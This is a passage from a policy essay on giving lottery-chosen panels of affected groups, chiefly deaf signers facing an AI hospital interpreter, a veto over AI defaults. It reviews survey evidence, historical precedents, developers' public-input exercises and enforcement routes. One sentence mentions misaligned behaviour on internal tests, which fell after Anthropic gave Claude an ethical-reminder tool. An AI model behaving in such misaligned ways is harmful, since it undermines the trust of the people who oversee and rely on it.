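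The verdict was only advice. Premier Jay Weatherill at first signaled that the debate was not over, because he had to consider the whole community's views. The following week the opposition leader declared the plan dead, and the head of a business group credited the opposition and the jury with killing it. Months later Weatherill also called it dead. This later history comes from an article reposted on linksunten, an activist website, so it deserves some caution, though it quotes all three men. The jury seems to have mattered a great deal, but a major political party also opposed the plan.

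### What surveys have found

The surveys measure whether people do accept lottery-chosen bodies, which is a separate question from whether they should.

*Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 14,043 people in 15 Western European countries. Support for these assemblies was higher among people with less education, people who doubted their own political competence, and people hostile to elites. Pilet and colleagues call these supporters "enraged" rather than "engaged".

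In an experiment within the survey, Pilet and colleagues showed randomly chosen respondents the real level of public support in their country for three policies. Support for citizens' assemblies rose when respondents learned that other people shared their opinions. Many people apparently like an assembly partly because they expect it to agree with them. If so, a signer who knows that most signers share her view would welcome a panel, and one who knows she is in the minority might oppose it before it met.

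Goldberg and colleagues directly tested how binding power affects people's choice of mini-public. In late 2021 and early 2022 they showed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland five pairs of imaginary mini-publics each and asked them to choose one from each pair. They randomly varied nine features of the mini-publics, including size, topic, the margin of the vote and power, to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a mini-public.

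People were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a mini-public with binding power than one that advised elected officials, a mild dislike that was almost the same in all three countries. Adding politicians, civil servants and stakeholders to the discussion had a larger effect, making people 5.7 points more likely to choose the mini-public. This is a small argument for letting outsiders join part of the discussion on a panel of signers.

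Respondents also preferred panels of about 500 members to panels of about 20, and decisions backed by a majority of about 71% to decisions backed by 52%. The second preference conflicts with the statistical case for a simple majority. People outside the panel would probably find a veto by 23 votes to 22 hard to accept.

The respondents were judging decisions on climate change and refugees, which elected politicians normally make. People may mind less when a panel overrules a company, since nobody elected the company, or they may mind more if people from a group they don't belong to switch off a product they like. The experiment can't settle this. Also, between 40% and 50% of respondents in each country had never heard of mini-publics before.

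Trust in other citizens mattered more than trust in politicians. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with high trust in ordinary citizens as decision-makers rated mini-publics 5.56 on average, compared with 4.31 among people with low trust. Those with high trust were also more open to giving mini-publics binding power. The 264 respondents who had taken part in a mini-public gave an average rating of 5.53, compared with 4.82 for everyone else, but people who agree to serve probably liked the idea already. Before holding a panel, a developer could find out how much signers trust other signers to decide for them.

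### Losing, and seeing people like yourself

Respondents in the same experiment were more likely to choose a mini-public when they liked its conclusion. More encouragingly, people in Northern Ireland supported decision-making by a citizens' assembly even when they disagreed with the decision, though those with strong ideological views were less supportive. A signer who has campaigned for human interpreters for ten years may feel just as strongly about the on-screen signer.

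These findings don't show what people do after losing. A veto over an AI default doesn't depend on public obedience, because the developer switches the default off. Signers who reject the verdict can still complain, campaign, or turn on the panelists, and how they rate a hypothetical process in a survey is a weak guide to whether they will.

People also care who is on the panel. Goldberg and colleagues cite research in which support rose when people felt that the members were like them. In an experiment with 1,308 people, Micha Germann found that involving a mini-public can make people see a decision process as substantially more legitimate. Germann also warns about even minor biases in the membership, which a panel of signers would almost certainly have. The Lisbon Citizens' Assembly, which did not use stratified selection, drew more white-collar and better-educated members than the city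 as a whole, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* A signer who left school at 15 might feel no better represented by a panel like that than by the association's board.

A binding panel does avoid the resentment people can feel when an authority asks for advice and ignores it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) note in *Scaling Up?* that earlier experiments had not considered the damage that ignoring advice might do. In a Belgian experiment that Goldberg and colleagues cite, people saw decisions as more legitimate when the authorities took up a mini-public's recommendations.

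Some assemblies have faced a harder test, a vote by the whole population on the same question. The British think tank Policy Exchange, in *Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), argues that assemblies have been poor predictors of the popular votes that followed them. A mismatch supports Lafont's point that people outside the room will not necessarily come to the same conclusion, though it does not prove that the assembly was wrong, because most voters had not heard the evidence.

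### Lotteries with the last word

The courts of ancient Athens, whose jurors were chosen by lot, had a power much like a veto. In the fourth century BC, any citizen could challenge a decree of the assembly as unlawful, and a court could annul it.

Signers would lack a reason that Athenians had for accepting their courts' rulings. Each year the courts drew on a pool of 6,000 men, out of perhaps 30,000 adult male citizens, so a man who lost one case could expect to judge others. If a developer convened a new panel of 45 signers every year for 20 years, only about 1% of the UK's signers would ever serve.

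Trial juries also bind people who did not choose them, but much of their authority comes from other institutions. Lawmakers and earlier courts have settled the law, a judge explains it to the jurors, and a convicted defendant can usually appeal. A panel on the hospital default would have no law to apply. It would decide both what counts as harm and how much harm is too much, so a signer who disagreed could not point to a rule the panel had misapplied.

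The mayor of Gdańsk, Poland, promised to carry out any recommendation supported by at least 80% of an assembly chosen by lottery. The assemblies' power came from an elected politician, whom voters could remove if they thought he had given away too much. A company's chief executive could make the same promise to a panel of signers, but signers could not vote the executive out for breaking it.

Several political theorists have proposed a permanent body called a tribunate, named after the officials who could block measures on behalf of the common people in the Roman Republic. John McCormick's version comes close to a group veto. He would draw 51 Americans by lot, excluding the wealthy and the political elite, and let them veto one act of Congress during their year in office. A similar limit on a panel's veto might reassure people outside the affected group, because members would have to save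 it for something serious.

*Constituency Juries* (2025) sets out a way to combine a lottery with elections. About 50 randomly chosen constituents would question their elected representative every month. Service would be compulsory and last three months. The jury could censure the representative or trigger a recall election, in which voters would decide whether to remove them.

This answers much of Lafont's objection, since people outside the jury keep the final say. A panel of signers could similarly suspend a default until all signers had voted on it. But as Lafont notes about mini-publics, voters who don't know the panel's reasons would vote on their first impressions, and the benefit of the hearings would be lost.

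The people such panels would bind tend to support them least. In 2006 Ségolène Royal, then seeking the French Socialist Party's presidential nomination, suggested that citizens' juries should scrutinize elected politicians. A poll found 59% of the public in favor and 34% against, but one deputy asked whether she wanted people's courts in the style of Pol Pot or Mao, and she withdrew the idea a week later. Elected politicians in Northern Ireland also opposed letting a citizens' assembly make decisions, though they were more willing to receive its recommendations.

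### When somebody already has the right to decide

Some groups have governing institutions of their own, and a lottery can bypass them. In *Who gets to be an 'ordinary New Zealander'?* (2019), the Māori writer Nadine Hura describes a conference in Wellington about holding a citizens' assembly on climate change. She distrusted representation by numbers in a country where colonization had already decimated the Indigenous population. She also pointed out that her brother, who has never voted, is not on the electoral roll and so would not be in the lottery.

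Better lists and quotas might solve those problems, but they would not answer Hura's main objection. Māori leaders signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown in 1840 without giving up their own forms of government, and she asks why Māori would now want to improve a system they never agreed to. Māori had also done similar work themselves. Thousands of people attended the 252 meetings on constitutional change that a Māori working group held around the country between 2012 and 2015.

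Beausoleil (2025), in *Decolonizing Deliberation*, follows a mostly non-Māori group that formed at that conference to design a climate assembly that would respect the treaty. The group eventually chose the city of Porirua, where Ngāti Toa is the only iwi, or tribe. Ngāti Toa's leaders planned two assemblies that would consider the same questions with the same materials. Ngāti Toa would hold one under its own rules, and members of the other would be chosen by lottery from the whole city. A third meeting would then look for shared recommendations, while Ngāti Toa kept control of decisions within its own authority.

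Beausoleil is the project's evaluator and submitted the article for publication only with Ngāti Toa's approval, so the account is sympathetic. It also describes the planning rather than the results. The group formed in 2019, and the assembly was only getting under way in 2025. Beausoleil counts the years spent building trust as a strength, but a developer that updates its model every few months would find such a schedule very difficult.

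The Māori critique concerns who has the right to decide, so making the panel more accurate doesn't answer it. Suppose an AI system offers to write stories in an Indigenous language, and the nation's elected council refuses permission. If the developer then draws 45 members of the nation by lot and they say yes, the developer has gone around the council, even if the panel perfectly reflects the members' views. The developer could also keep both routes open and use whichever one gave the answer it wanted.

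A nation could still decide to choose a panel by lot itself. If its council convened the panel and agreed to respect the verdict, the panel would have the council's authority behind it. Members who thought their leaders were out of touch could press for such a panel through the nation's own procedures.

Deaf signers have no such institution for a panel to bypass, and those who never joined the British Deaf Association have not given it any right to decide for them.

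### Organizations that last

Another argument for organizations does apply to signers. Some political scientists argue that people who lose in a democracy accept the result because they may win next time, and in the meantime parties, unions and associations bargain for them. A panel that meets once and disbands gives the losing side no chance to win later.

David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the American debate over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. The algorithm weighed factors such as age and medical history, and could determine who lived and who died. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to make room for patients and donor families. Reaching an agreement took a decade. Not everyone was happy with it, but most of those involved could accept it, and years of dealing with each other had given them some sense of common purpose.

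Organizations can also mobilize large numbers of people. The multi-faith coalition ISAIAH in Minnesota includes churches, 46 Muslim centers and community groups, and about 500 child-care centers. It was a core part of the campaign for a package of social legislation that passed in 2023, although supporters had only a one-vote majority in the state senate. A panel of 45 signers who have gone home can't put that kind of pressure on a hospital or a government.

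Both of these campaigns succeeded, but plenty of others go on for ten years and fail. An on-screen signer might go through dozens of versions in the time it took to agree on the kidney formula. And staying involved in the process only helps people who are part of it. A person who signs but doesn't belong to the national association has no better chance of changing its next decision than of changing the panel's.

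A panel's verdict can strengthen an organization, though. Lafont thinks that minorities could use a mini-public's conclusions as independent evidence, which like-minded campaigners could not supply. A hospital can easily discount an association that has demanded human interpreters for years. It would be harder to dismiss 45 signers chosen by lot who had listened to the hospital's case and still wanted the screen switched off. The association would still be there to remind the hospital of their verdict when the next version arrived.

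## What say have AI developers given to panels so far?

AI developers have asked the public for advice several times, but there seems to be no published case of a developer giving a panel from an affected group a veto or promising to obey its verdict. Participants talked to each other in some of these exercises and answered questions alone in others. The European Commission and the Belgian government have gathered ordinary citizens to discuss new technology, and two researchers who watched both events concluded that the events mainly built support for existing policy. A company could commit itself to obeying a panel, but a large customer or a law would hold it to that more reliably.

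### Surveys, forums and interviews

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore reviews what the largest developers have done. She urges their chief executives to do much more and advised OpenAI on its 2023 program, so she is not a neutral observer. The last two rows of the table come from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), and the rest come from her essay.

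| Exercise | Who took part | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in virtual reality, in small online groups |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Gave considered opinions on AI chatbots |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Supplied principles for training a model |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Tested ways of collecting public input |
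| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer how they use AI and what they hope for |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | Discussed how good character forms |

Neither OpenAI's 2025 account nor Anthropic's 2026 account mentions a lottery or a session for people particularly affected by one AI behavior. The British signers' discussions of AI translation and Google's committee of deaf organizations come closer, but the discussions don't bind any developer, and the committee is made up of organizations rather than ordinary signers.

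OpenAI's 2025 exercise shows most clearly how public input reaches a model. Each participant saw five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The participants and the reasoning model agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

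A reasoning model and a researcher separately turned those gaps into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company accepted a change on political content for broad audiences, declined one on political content tailored to particular people, and postponed a decision about erotica.

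OpenAI had a fair reason to keep the final decision for itself. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt can't tell whether a looser rule would help a campaign manipulate voters on a large scale. The company concluded it needed more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. But it did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, which would have taken little effort.

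The exercise would almost certainly have missed a problem like the hospital default. OpenAI looked for preferences shared by the whole crowd, which would have included about one signer if signers were as common among the participants as they are in the UK. OpenAI also required participants to read English, which would exclude some signers. It chose the prompts itself, so on-screen interpreting would have come up only if someone at the company had thought of it.

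In a follow-up study, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from -10 to 10 and could add their own. OpenAI did not show these additions to other participants, which protected them from the conformity that can distort a panel's vote but also kept them from learning from one another. OpenAI had run pilots with around 1,000 people before the 2025 exercise, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continuing investment in public feedback.

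### What Anthropic and Meta did next

Anthropic's 2023 exercise probably gave the public more direct influence. The company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to gather principles from the public through what Anthropic called an online deliberation process, and trained a model on them. Anthropic thought this might be one of the first times members of the public had collectively directed a language model's behavior. Landemore reports that in some areas this model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles. If so, public input can improve a model by a standard engineers already use, though one experiment can't show how often it does.

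Anthropic did not use the same process for its current rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges outside reviewers. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote the document with help from a handful of experts, although tens of millions of people talk to the model.

The religious and philosophical discussions of 2026 are closer to consulting leaders than to holding a jury. They did produce an idea that a survey probably would not have. Scholars of character formation kept returning to the way a mentor can act as an outside conscience, and Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misaligned behavior fell markedly on several internal tests, though Anthropic does not yet know how much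 of the drop came from the reminder and how much from the pause. A theologian may be a much better source of such ideas than a random member of a congregation, but a theologian's opinion is weak evidence of whether ordinary believers mind how Claude answers questions about their faith. Anthropic promises only that the conversations might inform its work.

Meta's forums look most like mini-publics because participants talked to each other. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the first one. In September 2025, after all three forums, the lab's associate director responded to reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines. Her article, *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025), argued that a small group of people behind closed doors still frequently decides how AI behaves, at Meta and across the industry. Her lab organizes public deliberation, so she has an interest in recommending it,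 but she also had good reason to say so if the forums had changed who decides.

In 2023, OpenAI ran a roundtable with the Collective Intelligence Project after a survey of about 1,000 Americans. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, summed up the mood in a conversation published by the country's Ministry of Digital Affairs as a wish for OpenAI to be more accountable to its users. More surveys followed, but surveys don't give users a way to hold a company to account.

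### Two official panels on technology

The EU calls a mini-public drawn from the whole population a "citizens' panel". In 2023 the European Commission convened 150 people for three weekends to discuss virtual worlds (simulated online environments such as the metaverse). In 2024 the Belgian government, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, convened 60 Belgians to discuss AI. Petit and Oleart attended every session of both panels for *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026).

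The Commission asked what vision, principles and actions should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question did not allow participants to answer that the EU should not support virtual worlds at all. Participants made collages of good and bad futures before they had learned much about the technology, and those collages became the basis of the recommendations. An improvisational theater troupe gave comic answers to their questions alongside the experts' real ones. In the final working group, one participant still asked what the metaverse was.

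Commission staff were the largest group among the experts, followed by academics, then company representatives and consultants. The organizers played a three-minute promotional film by the carmaker Renault about its use of virtual worlds, and no critic responded to it. More than a quarter of the 23 final recommendations concerned research, innovation and the labor market. Only one mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation. When the Commission published its policy on virtual worlds that July, it used the recommendations mostly to support its own arguments.

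The Belgian exercise began about two months after the EU's institutions had agreed on their main AI law, so the participants could not influence that law. The organizers gave them no briefing papers at the start, but did give them a list of books and films, including books by Microsoft executives and the series *Black Mirror*. More than 40 experts took part, but Petit and Oleart saw none from trade unions or digital rights groups. When a participant asked why a discussion of AI in warfare covered Ukraine but not Gaza, a moderator cut in and moved to the next speaker. The group finished with nine loosely worded messages, which an official promised to pass on to politicians.

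Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", using ordinary people to make a settled policy look popular. They are openly critical of EU technology policy, and they cannot show what the participants would have recommended after hearing from a union or a privacy campaigner. Many people may sincerely want European companies to compete with American ones. The Belgian organizers' decision to change the experts for the last session is harder to explain innocently. They thought the participants had become too critical of AI and wanted to restore balance. But by Petit and Oleart's account, most of the earlier experts had been positive about AI, so the participants seem to have formed their doubts despite the experts.

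A veto would remove one of these problems, because the panel could always say no. It would not stop an organizer from changing the witnesses when the panel leans toward a decision the organizer dislikes. Experienced consultants ran both events for public authorities, so having someone other than the developer run a panel is not enough to make it independent. The panel also needs a rule against replacing witnesses partway through without the consent of both sides.

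Even permanent assemblies usually only advise. The Brussels regional parliament regularly brings together 15 of its members and 45 residents chosen by lottery to propose policies. A reporter who attended an assembly on waste for Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) notes that elected politicians still decide which proposals to adopt, and that most of the assemblies' supporters she interviewed prefer this arrangement.

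Outside government, more groups advocate for such panels than run them. DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes assemblies chosen by lottery, argues that they should shape how companies develop and deploy AI, but says it has no active project on this. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies, sent recommendations to the organizers of a global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. In September, it was working on a toolkit for running community assemblies.

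### Proposals that go further

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, argue that everyone an AI system affects is entitled to help govern it. They draw on the philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who thought that residents, not only planners, should shape a city. They give four reasons: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, systems trained on large datasets can miss what minorities value, a few companies that filter everyone's information could narrow what people believe, and the public produced much of the training data.

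The first two grounds support a say for signers especially well. Mushkani and colleagues also rank forms of participation. On the first tier, people can only use a product and fill in feedback forms. On the next, a company takes in some public input but keeps control. All the developers' exercises above belong on one of these two tiers. But Mushkani and colleagues defend a general right to shape AI, which is wider than a veto and does not settle whether 45 signers or an association's board should exercise it.

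Other proposals would give power to a sample of the whole public. Landemore wants the AI companies to consult hundreds of millions of their users, then hold online deliberations, and finally convene assemblies in many countries, leading to a global one. No court would enforce the resulting document. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained weight over decades even though governments often violate it. A deaf signer who lost her interpreter this year could not wait that long. Landemore also sees a danger in letting AI models summarize the answers, because they tend to compress the world's moral diversity. She would report results by region to keep differences visible, but deaf signers live in every region, so regional results would not show their views separately.

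In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) reply in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators brought in by a company to judge it against its own thresholds cannot reassure its rivals. They want a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. This division of labor would also suit the hospital default, where evaluators could measure how often the machine misreads a sign and a panel could decide what error rate is acceptable.

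*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that, for emergencies, an assembly should set limits in advance on what officials may do, and could also judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Limits agreed in advance would suit products that change every few months, because a panel would not have to meet again for each update that stayed within them.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a representative council of 100 people from across the United States, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three constitutions for AI from a pool of drafts, some of them by leading developers. This resembles a veto, because the council could reject drafts but not write a better one. The weakness is the training, since experts from government and industry would compile the materials.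 One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies with authority to set binding goals and limits, and cites the Irish assemblies on marriage and abortion as support. Those assemblies are good evidence that ordinary people can handle hard questions, but their recommendations were not binding, because Irish voters made the final decisions in referendums.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose that affected people hold the veto themselves. They write about military and surveillance uses of AI, and want bodies that can stop a system's transfer or deployment. They describe the general idea of a veto fairly fully. It would apply only when a case meets conditions set in advance, such as surveillance aimed at a marginalized group, and would include collective decisions, appeals and protection against retaliation.

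They argue for the community's role much more briefly. In one passage, representatives of a surveilled community share power equally with technical experts, and in another the community holds the veto directly. These arrangements are very different because a community with half the seats can be outvoted if one of its members changes sides. In the main argument, they also don't explain how the representatives would be chosen, which a lottery is meant to settle.

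Sahoo and colleagues add a small mathematical model of why voluntary restraint fails. In one part, each organization in a chain of n bears 1/n of the responsibility, and the chance that all of them coordinate is α^(n − 1), so the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n − 1)/n. With their default values of six organizations and α = 0.95, that share is about 13%.

In the other part, each organization chooses how much restraint to show, from 0 to 1. The more it shows, the more business it loses to less scrupulous rivals. With the default values, all the organizations settle at 0.15.

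The model then sets the enforceable share to 100% whenever a veto exists and restraint to whatever level the veto requires, so it assumes that everyone obeys the veto. The first half is still useful because it explains why a developer might want to obey a panel but fail to if its competitors don't have a panel.

### What would make a company obey?

A company could start by writing the veto into its own policy. OpenAI, for example, could state in the Model Spec that a default stays off after a panel of the affected group has rejected it, and publish each verdict. This would take little effort, and breaking the promise in public would be embarrassing. But OpenAI could later rewrite the rule. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so a more important internal rule could override a panel's verdict.

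*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review, objects that Claude's constitution leaves decisions to Anthropic by placing the company above the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it. The article adds that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to settle questions the public should still be debating. A promise to obey panels would be open to the same criticism if the company chose which questions to send them.

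A contract is harder to abandon because the other party could sue if the developer ignored a verdict. The developer could sign one with a national deaf association or an independent trust. The panel would be a poor party because its members go home after the vote. The association could therefore enforce verdicts without deciding them. The developer would still have to agree to sign, and it could refuse to renew the contract after losing a vote it cared about.

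Procurement is probably the strongest practical lever over the hospital default. A national health service could require every supplier of a hospital assistant to let a panel of signers switch off the on-screen signer, and could withhold payment from any supplier that refused. Because the condition would apply to every bidder, no company would lose the sale to a rival for accepting it. Sahoo and colleagues similarly suggest that funders could make research grants conditional on enforceable safeguards. The Inala jury's veto works in much the same way, since the health service controls access to its patients.

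The buyer may not want the clause. Hospitals that save money on interpreters, for example, have a reason to leave it out. Procurement also works only when there is a big buyer. Nobody buys a consumer chatbot on behalf of people who use illegal drugs, so a panel on the rule about drug doses would need some other source of power.

A law could cover both cases by requiring any company that offers an AI system in the country to suspend a default after a properly run panel rejects it, and fining those that refuse. It would bind competitors equally and survive a change of management. Because elected politicians would grant the power and could take it back, the hearing taxpayer would have more say than under a private contract. Such a law would be hard to draft, because lawmakers would have to define which groups may demand a panel and for which behaviors. A loose definition could let dozens of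 groups block each other's defaults, while a tight one could again leave out small groups such as deafblind signers.

The article on Claude's constitution goes further and argues that some questions belong only to public institutions. It says, for example, that neither a company's constitution nor a contract can settle whether an AI system should pick bombing targets. A signing default in a hospital is a much smaller matter, and a purchasing clause might well be enough. A health service could add the clause when it next renews the contract, without waiting for Parliament.

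## How would such a veto work from first notice to final verdict?

The developer would announce the default before releasing it, signers could ask for a review, and a panel would hear evidence and vote, all within about three months. If the panel refused the default, the developer could propose a narrower version, though it would often be wise to offer one before the vote. No developer or government is known to run a procedure like this, so every step is a proposal, and some steps would probably fail when the first few panels tried them.

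The closest published model, *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), describes how a city could control AI systems that score its streets or generate pictures of planned ones. A project team would need authorization at five points, from the first idea to routine maintenance. Standing groups of residents could recommend a pause when complaints cluster or when officials use a system for something nobody approved, but a committee of the city council would authorize any wider use. Mushkani's two case studies in Montréal tested ways of collecting residents' judgments, not the power to pause, so they don't show how long a pause would last or how often a city would order one.

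Suppose a national health service has made the veto a condition of its contract for the hospital assistant. A possible timetable is:

| Week | Step | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Notice of the planned default | Developer |
| 0–3 | Request for a review | National association, or 300 signers |
| 4 | Check that the default falls mainly on signers; interim rule begins | Referee |
| 5–9 | Draw of the panel, wording of the question, independent trials | Organizer and test team |
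| 10–12 | Hearings, deliberation, secret vote | Panel |
| 13 | Publication of the verdict with reasons | Panel |
| Within two years | Expiry, or an earlier review if the system changes a lot | Referee |

Organizers can draw a panel in five weeks only if they already have a pool of volunteers, because recruiting a pool can take months.

### Notice and a request for review

The notice would explain in BSL and English what the default does, which patients will see it, what it replaces and when it starts. Mushkani recommends a one-page charter that also lists uses a system is not meant for. For the on-screen signer, the list might include consent to surgery. If a hospital used the screen for consent anyway, signers could get a review without first having to prove harm.

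The British Deaf Association complains that others have said signers will benefit from AI, with little effective engagement. Notice would at least let signers respond before hospitals change their bookings. But a developer can't announce an effect it hasn't noticed, so signers also need a way to request a review after launch.

The association will usually ask first, because it has staff who read notices. The petition is for signers who disagree with the association, and for cases the association would rather avoid, perhaps because the developer pays for one of its projects. Three hundred signatures would come from about one signer in 290. Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, proposes a similar right of petition as part of a legislature chosen by lot. He would have a separate randomly chosen council set the number of signatures, since a body that controls the agenda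 has a reason to make petitions difficult. For the same reason, neither the developer nor the association should choose the number here.

### Does the default fall mainly on signers?

An independent referee, such as an official at the health regulator, would decide whether signers are entitled to a panel. The referee would ask whether the default changes something important for signers but not for most other people, and whether a refusal would also mainly affect signers.

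The on-screen signer easily meets the first condition, because it appears only for patients whose records show that they sign. Deaf people communicate in many ways, as the US government's guide for hospitals, *Communicating with People Who Are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*, notes, and those who don't sign would never see it. It is less clear whether the signer meets the second condition. Doctors talk through the screen too, and a refusal could leave a doctor on the night shift having to communicate through written notes. But the patient has to live with the results of a misunderstood diagnosis, so the referee could reasonably decide that a refusal mainly affects signers.

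Many defaults would not meet both conditions. Shorter answers from the assistant might please some signers and annoy others, just as they might everyone else. The rule on drug doses meets the first condition for people who use illegal drugs but probably fails the second, since a refusal would also change what parents learn about paracetamol. In such a case, the panel could advise and an elected body could decide.

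### What happens in the meantime

The interim rule matters because one side usually gains from delay. If the default stays off until the verdict, its opponents get three months without it whenever the referee accepts a request. If it stays on, the developer gains by being slow to hand over data, and hospitals may stop booking interpreters before the panel has met.

A new default should probably stay off until a fixed deadline. If the panel hasn't voted by week 13, the developer may switch the default on, but the referee extends the deadline by a week for every week that the developer keeps the test team waiting. A default that is already running could stay on as long as the referee finds no evidence of serious harm and hospitals keep booking interpreters at the previous year's rate.

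The patient at the small hospital should not have to wait. During the review, a hospital could use the screen when no interpreter can come in time and the patient agrees. Some hospitals already do something similar with human interpreters on video. A spokesperson for a New York hospital network told Caruso that it sometimes uses them when a patient needs interpreting before an interpreter can get there in person. The exception would also give the panel real consultations to study, although most of them would be emergencies.

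One objection is that developers release new models faster than a panel can meet. For the hospital default, the developer could release the new model on schedule with the signer switched off. The objection is much stronger for behavior that training builds into a model, such as its tone toward a religious minority, because the developer may be unable to switch it off separately. A review before launch could then delay the whole product. It would be more realistic to review such behavior after launch and apply any refusal to the next version, but the group would live with the behavior for some months.

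### The question

The developer could submit up to three versions of the default, and the panel would vote on each. In the first, the machine signs by default for every signer. In the second, it signs by default only when no interpreter can come within an hour. In the third, it signs only when the patient asks. The panel could refuse any version but couldn't add one, so it would still hold only a veto.

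Each ballot would also state what happens if the panel refuses, because a panelist can't sensibly judge the screen without knowing whether the alternative is an interpreter or a notepad. Both sides would have to agree on this description as well as the question. The description will probably be harder to agree on, because the hospitals decide how many interpreters to book and may not want to commit themselves.

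### Evidence

The most useful evidence would be a side-by-side trial. Deaf volunteers would play patients, and doctors would follow scripts that include a drug name, a dose, a question about allergies and advice on when to come back. Some volunteers would use the machine, some a human interpreter, and some written notes. Afterwards each volunteer would sign back what the doctor had told them, and assessors who didn't know which method they had used would count the serious mistakes.

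The trial needs to be fairly large. If the machine made a serious mistake in 3% of consultations, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a trial of 100, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. So 100 consultations without a serious mistake rule out error rates above roughly 3%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. A trial of 300 might include only 15 deafblind signers, and 15 consultations without a serious mistake would rule out only rates above about 18% for them. The test team would therefore need to recruit many more deafblind volunteers than their share of the group would provide.

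Panelists should be skeptical of a single accuracy score. TechCabal's *Talksign debuts AI models for real-time ASL speech translation* (2026) reports that a Nigerian and British company claims 84.2% "semantic accuracy" for a system that turns American Sign Language into text or speech. The chief executive wants to use it in hospitals, among other places. If the figure means that about one statement in six comes out wrong, the system would get about five of a patient's 30 statements wrong. Those errors might be harmless in small talk but dangerous in a description of symptoms, and the score doesn't show where they occur.

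Google DeepMind reports a record score for its own sign-to-text model, but its published test examples cover topics such as the Cook Islands and a rugby tournament. The model still makes mistakes with tense, such as translating "kicked off" as "start". A doctor who reads "I take the tablets" when the patient signed "I took the tablets" may prescribe the wrong thing. The team also worked on one-handed signing, because people hold a phone in the other hand. Patients with a drip in one arm would also sign one-handed, so the trial should include some.

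If some hospitals have tried the screen first, the panel could also see transcripts from the pilot, with the patients' consent. A transcript shows only how the machine interpreted the patient, so panelists would have to watch its signing to judge what it told the patient. Recordings of the signing figure are easier to share than recordings of patients because they don't show a real person's face, though the organizers would still have to remove medical details that could identify someone.

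### Three weekends and a vote

Three weekends of seven-hour days add up to 42 hours, slightly more than the minimum newDemocracy recommends. On the first weekend, the signers could meet alone to write their questions and then hear the developer and the association. On the second, they could review the trial results and question doctors, interpreters and patients. On the third, they would deliberate and vote in secret.

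Bouricius would cut out the deliberation at this stage. In his design, other bodies discuss and draft laws, and a jury then hears arguments for and against one bill and votes by secret ballot without discussion. This removes the risk of group polarization among the voters. It also shortens the job to a day or two, according to newDemocracy's summary of the model, *Multi-Body Sortition*, so more people might volunteer. But jurors who never talk to each other can't correct each other's mistakes or publish shared reasons, and the developer needs to know why the panel refused. Because the veto is supposed to lead to a better version, discussion seems worth the risk of polarization.

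The panel would publish its vote on each version with the reasons on both sides. Mushkani's template for recording disagreements includes at least two distinct positions where they exist, the evidence people cited, and what remained unresolved. The panel could add what would change its mind. For example, if it refused because the machine misread eight drug names in 300 consultations, engineers would know what to fix. The developer would know that better accuracy wouldn't be enough if the panel's reason was that a person should tell you that you have cancer.

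An approval would not take away an individual patient's rights. *Minimum Standards for Video Remote Interpreting Services in Medical Settings*, a joint statement by NAD and an organization of deaf older people, points out that US law requires hospitals to communicate effectively with deaf patients. If the screen failed a patient, a US hospital could hardly defend itself by citing 45 other signers who had approved it.

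### How a refusal becomes an amendment

Suppose that 10 of the 45 panelists would accept the signing default everywhere, 18 would accept it only when no interpreter can come within an hour, 12 would accept it only at the patient's request, and five would not accept it at all. With 23 votes needed to block, the panel would refuse the default everywhere by 35 to 10 but allow it when no interpreter can come within an hour by 28 to 17. A developer that expected this would not spend three months on the first version. The veto can therefore change a default without being used. Some researchers who face the Inala jury already seem to plan their projects with the jury in mind.

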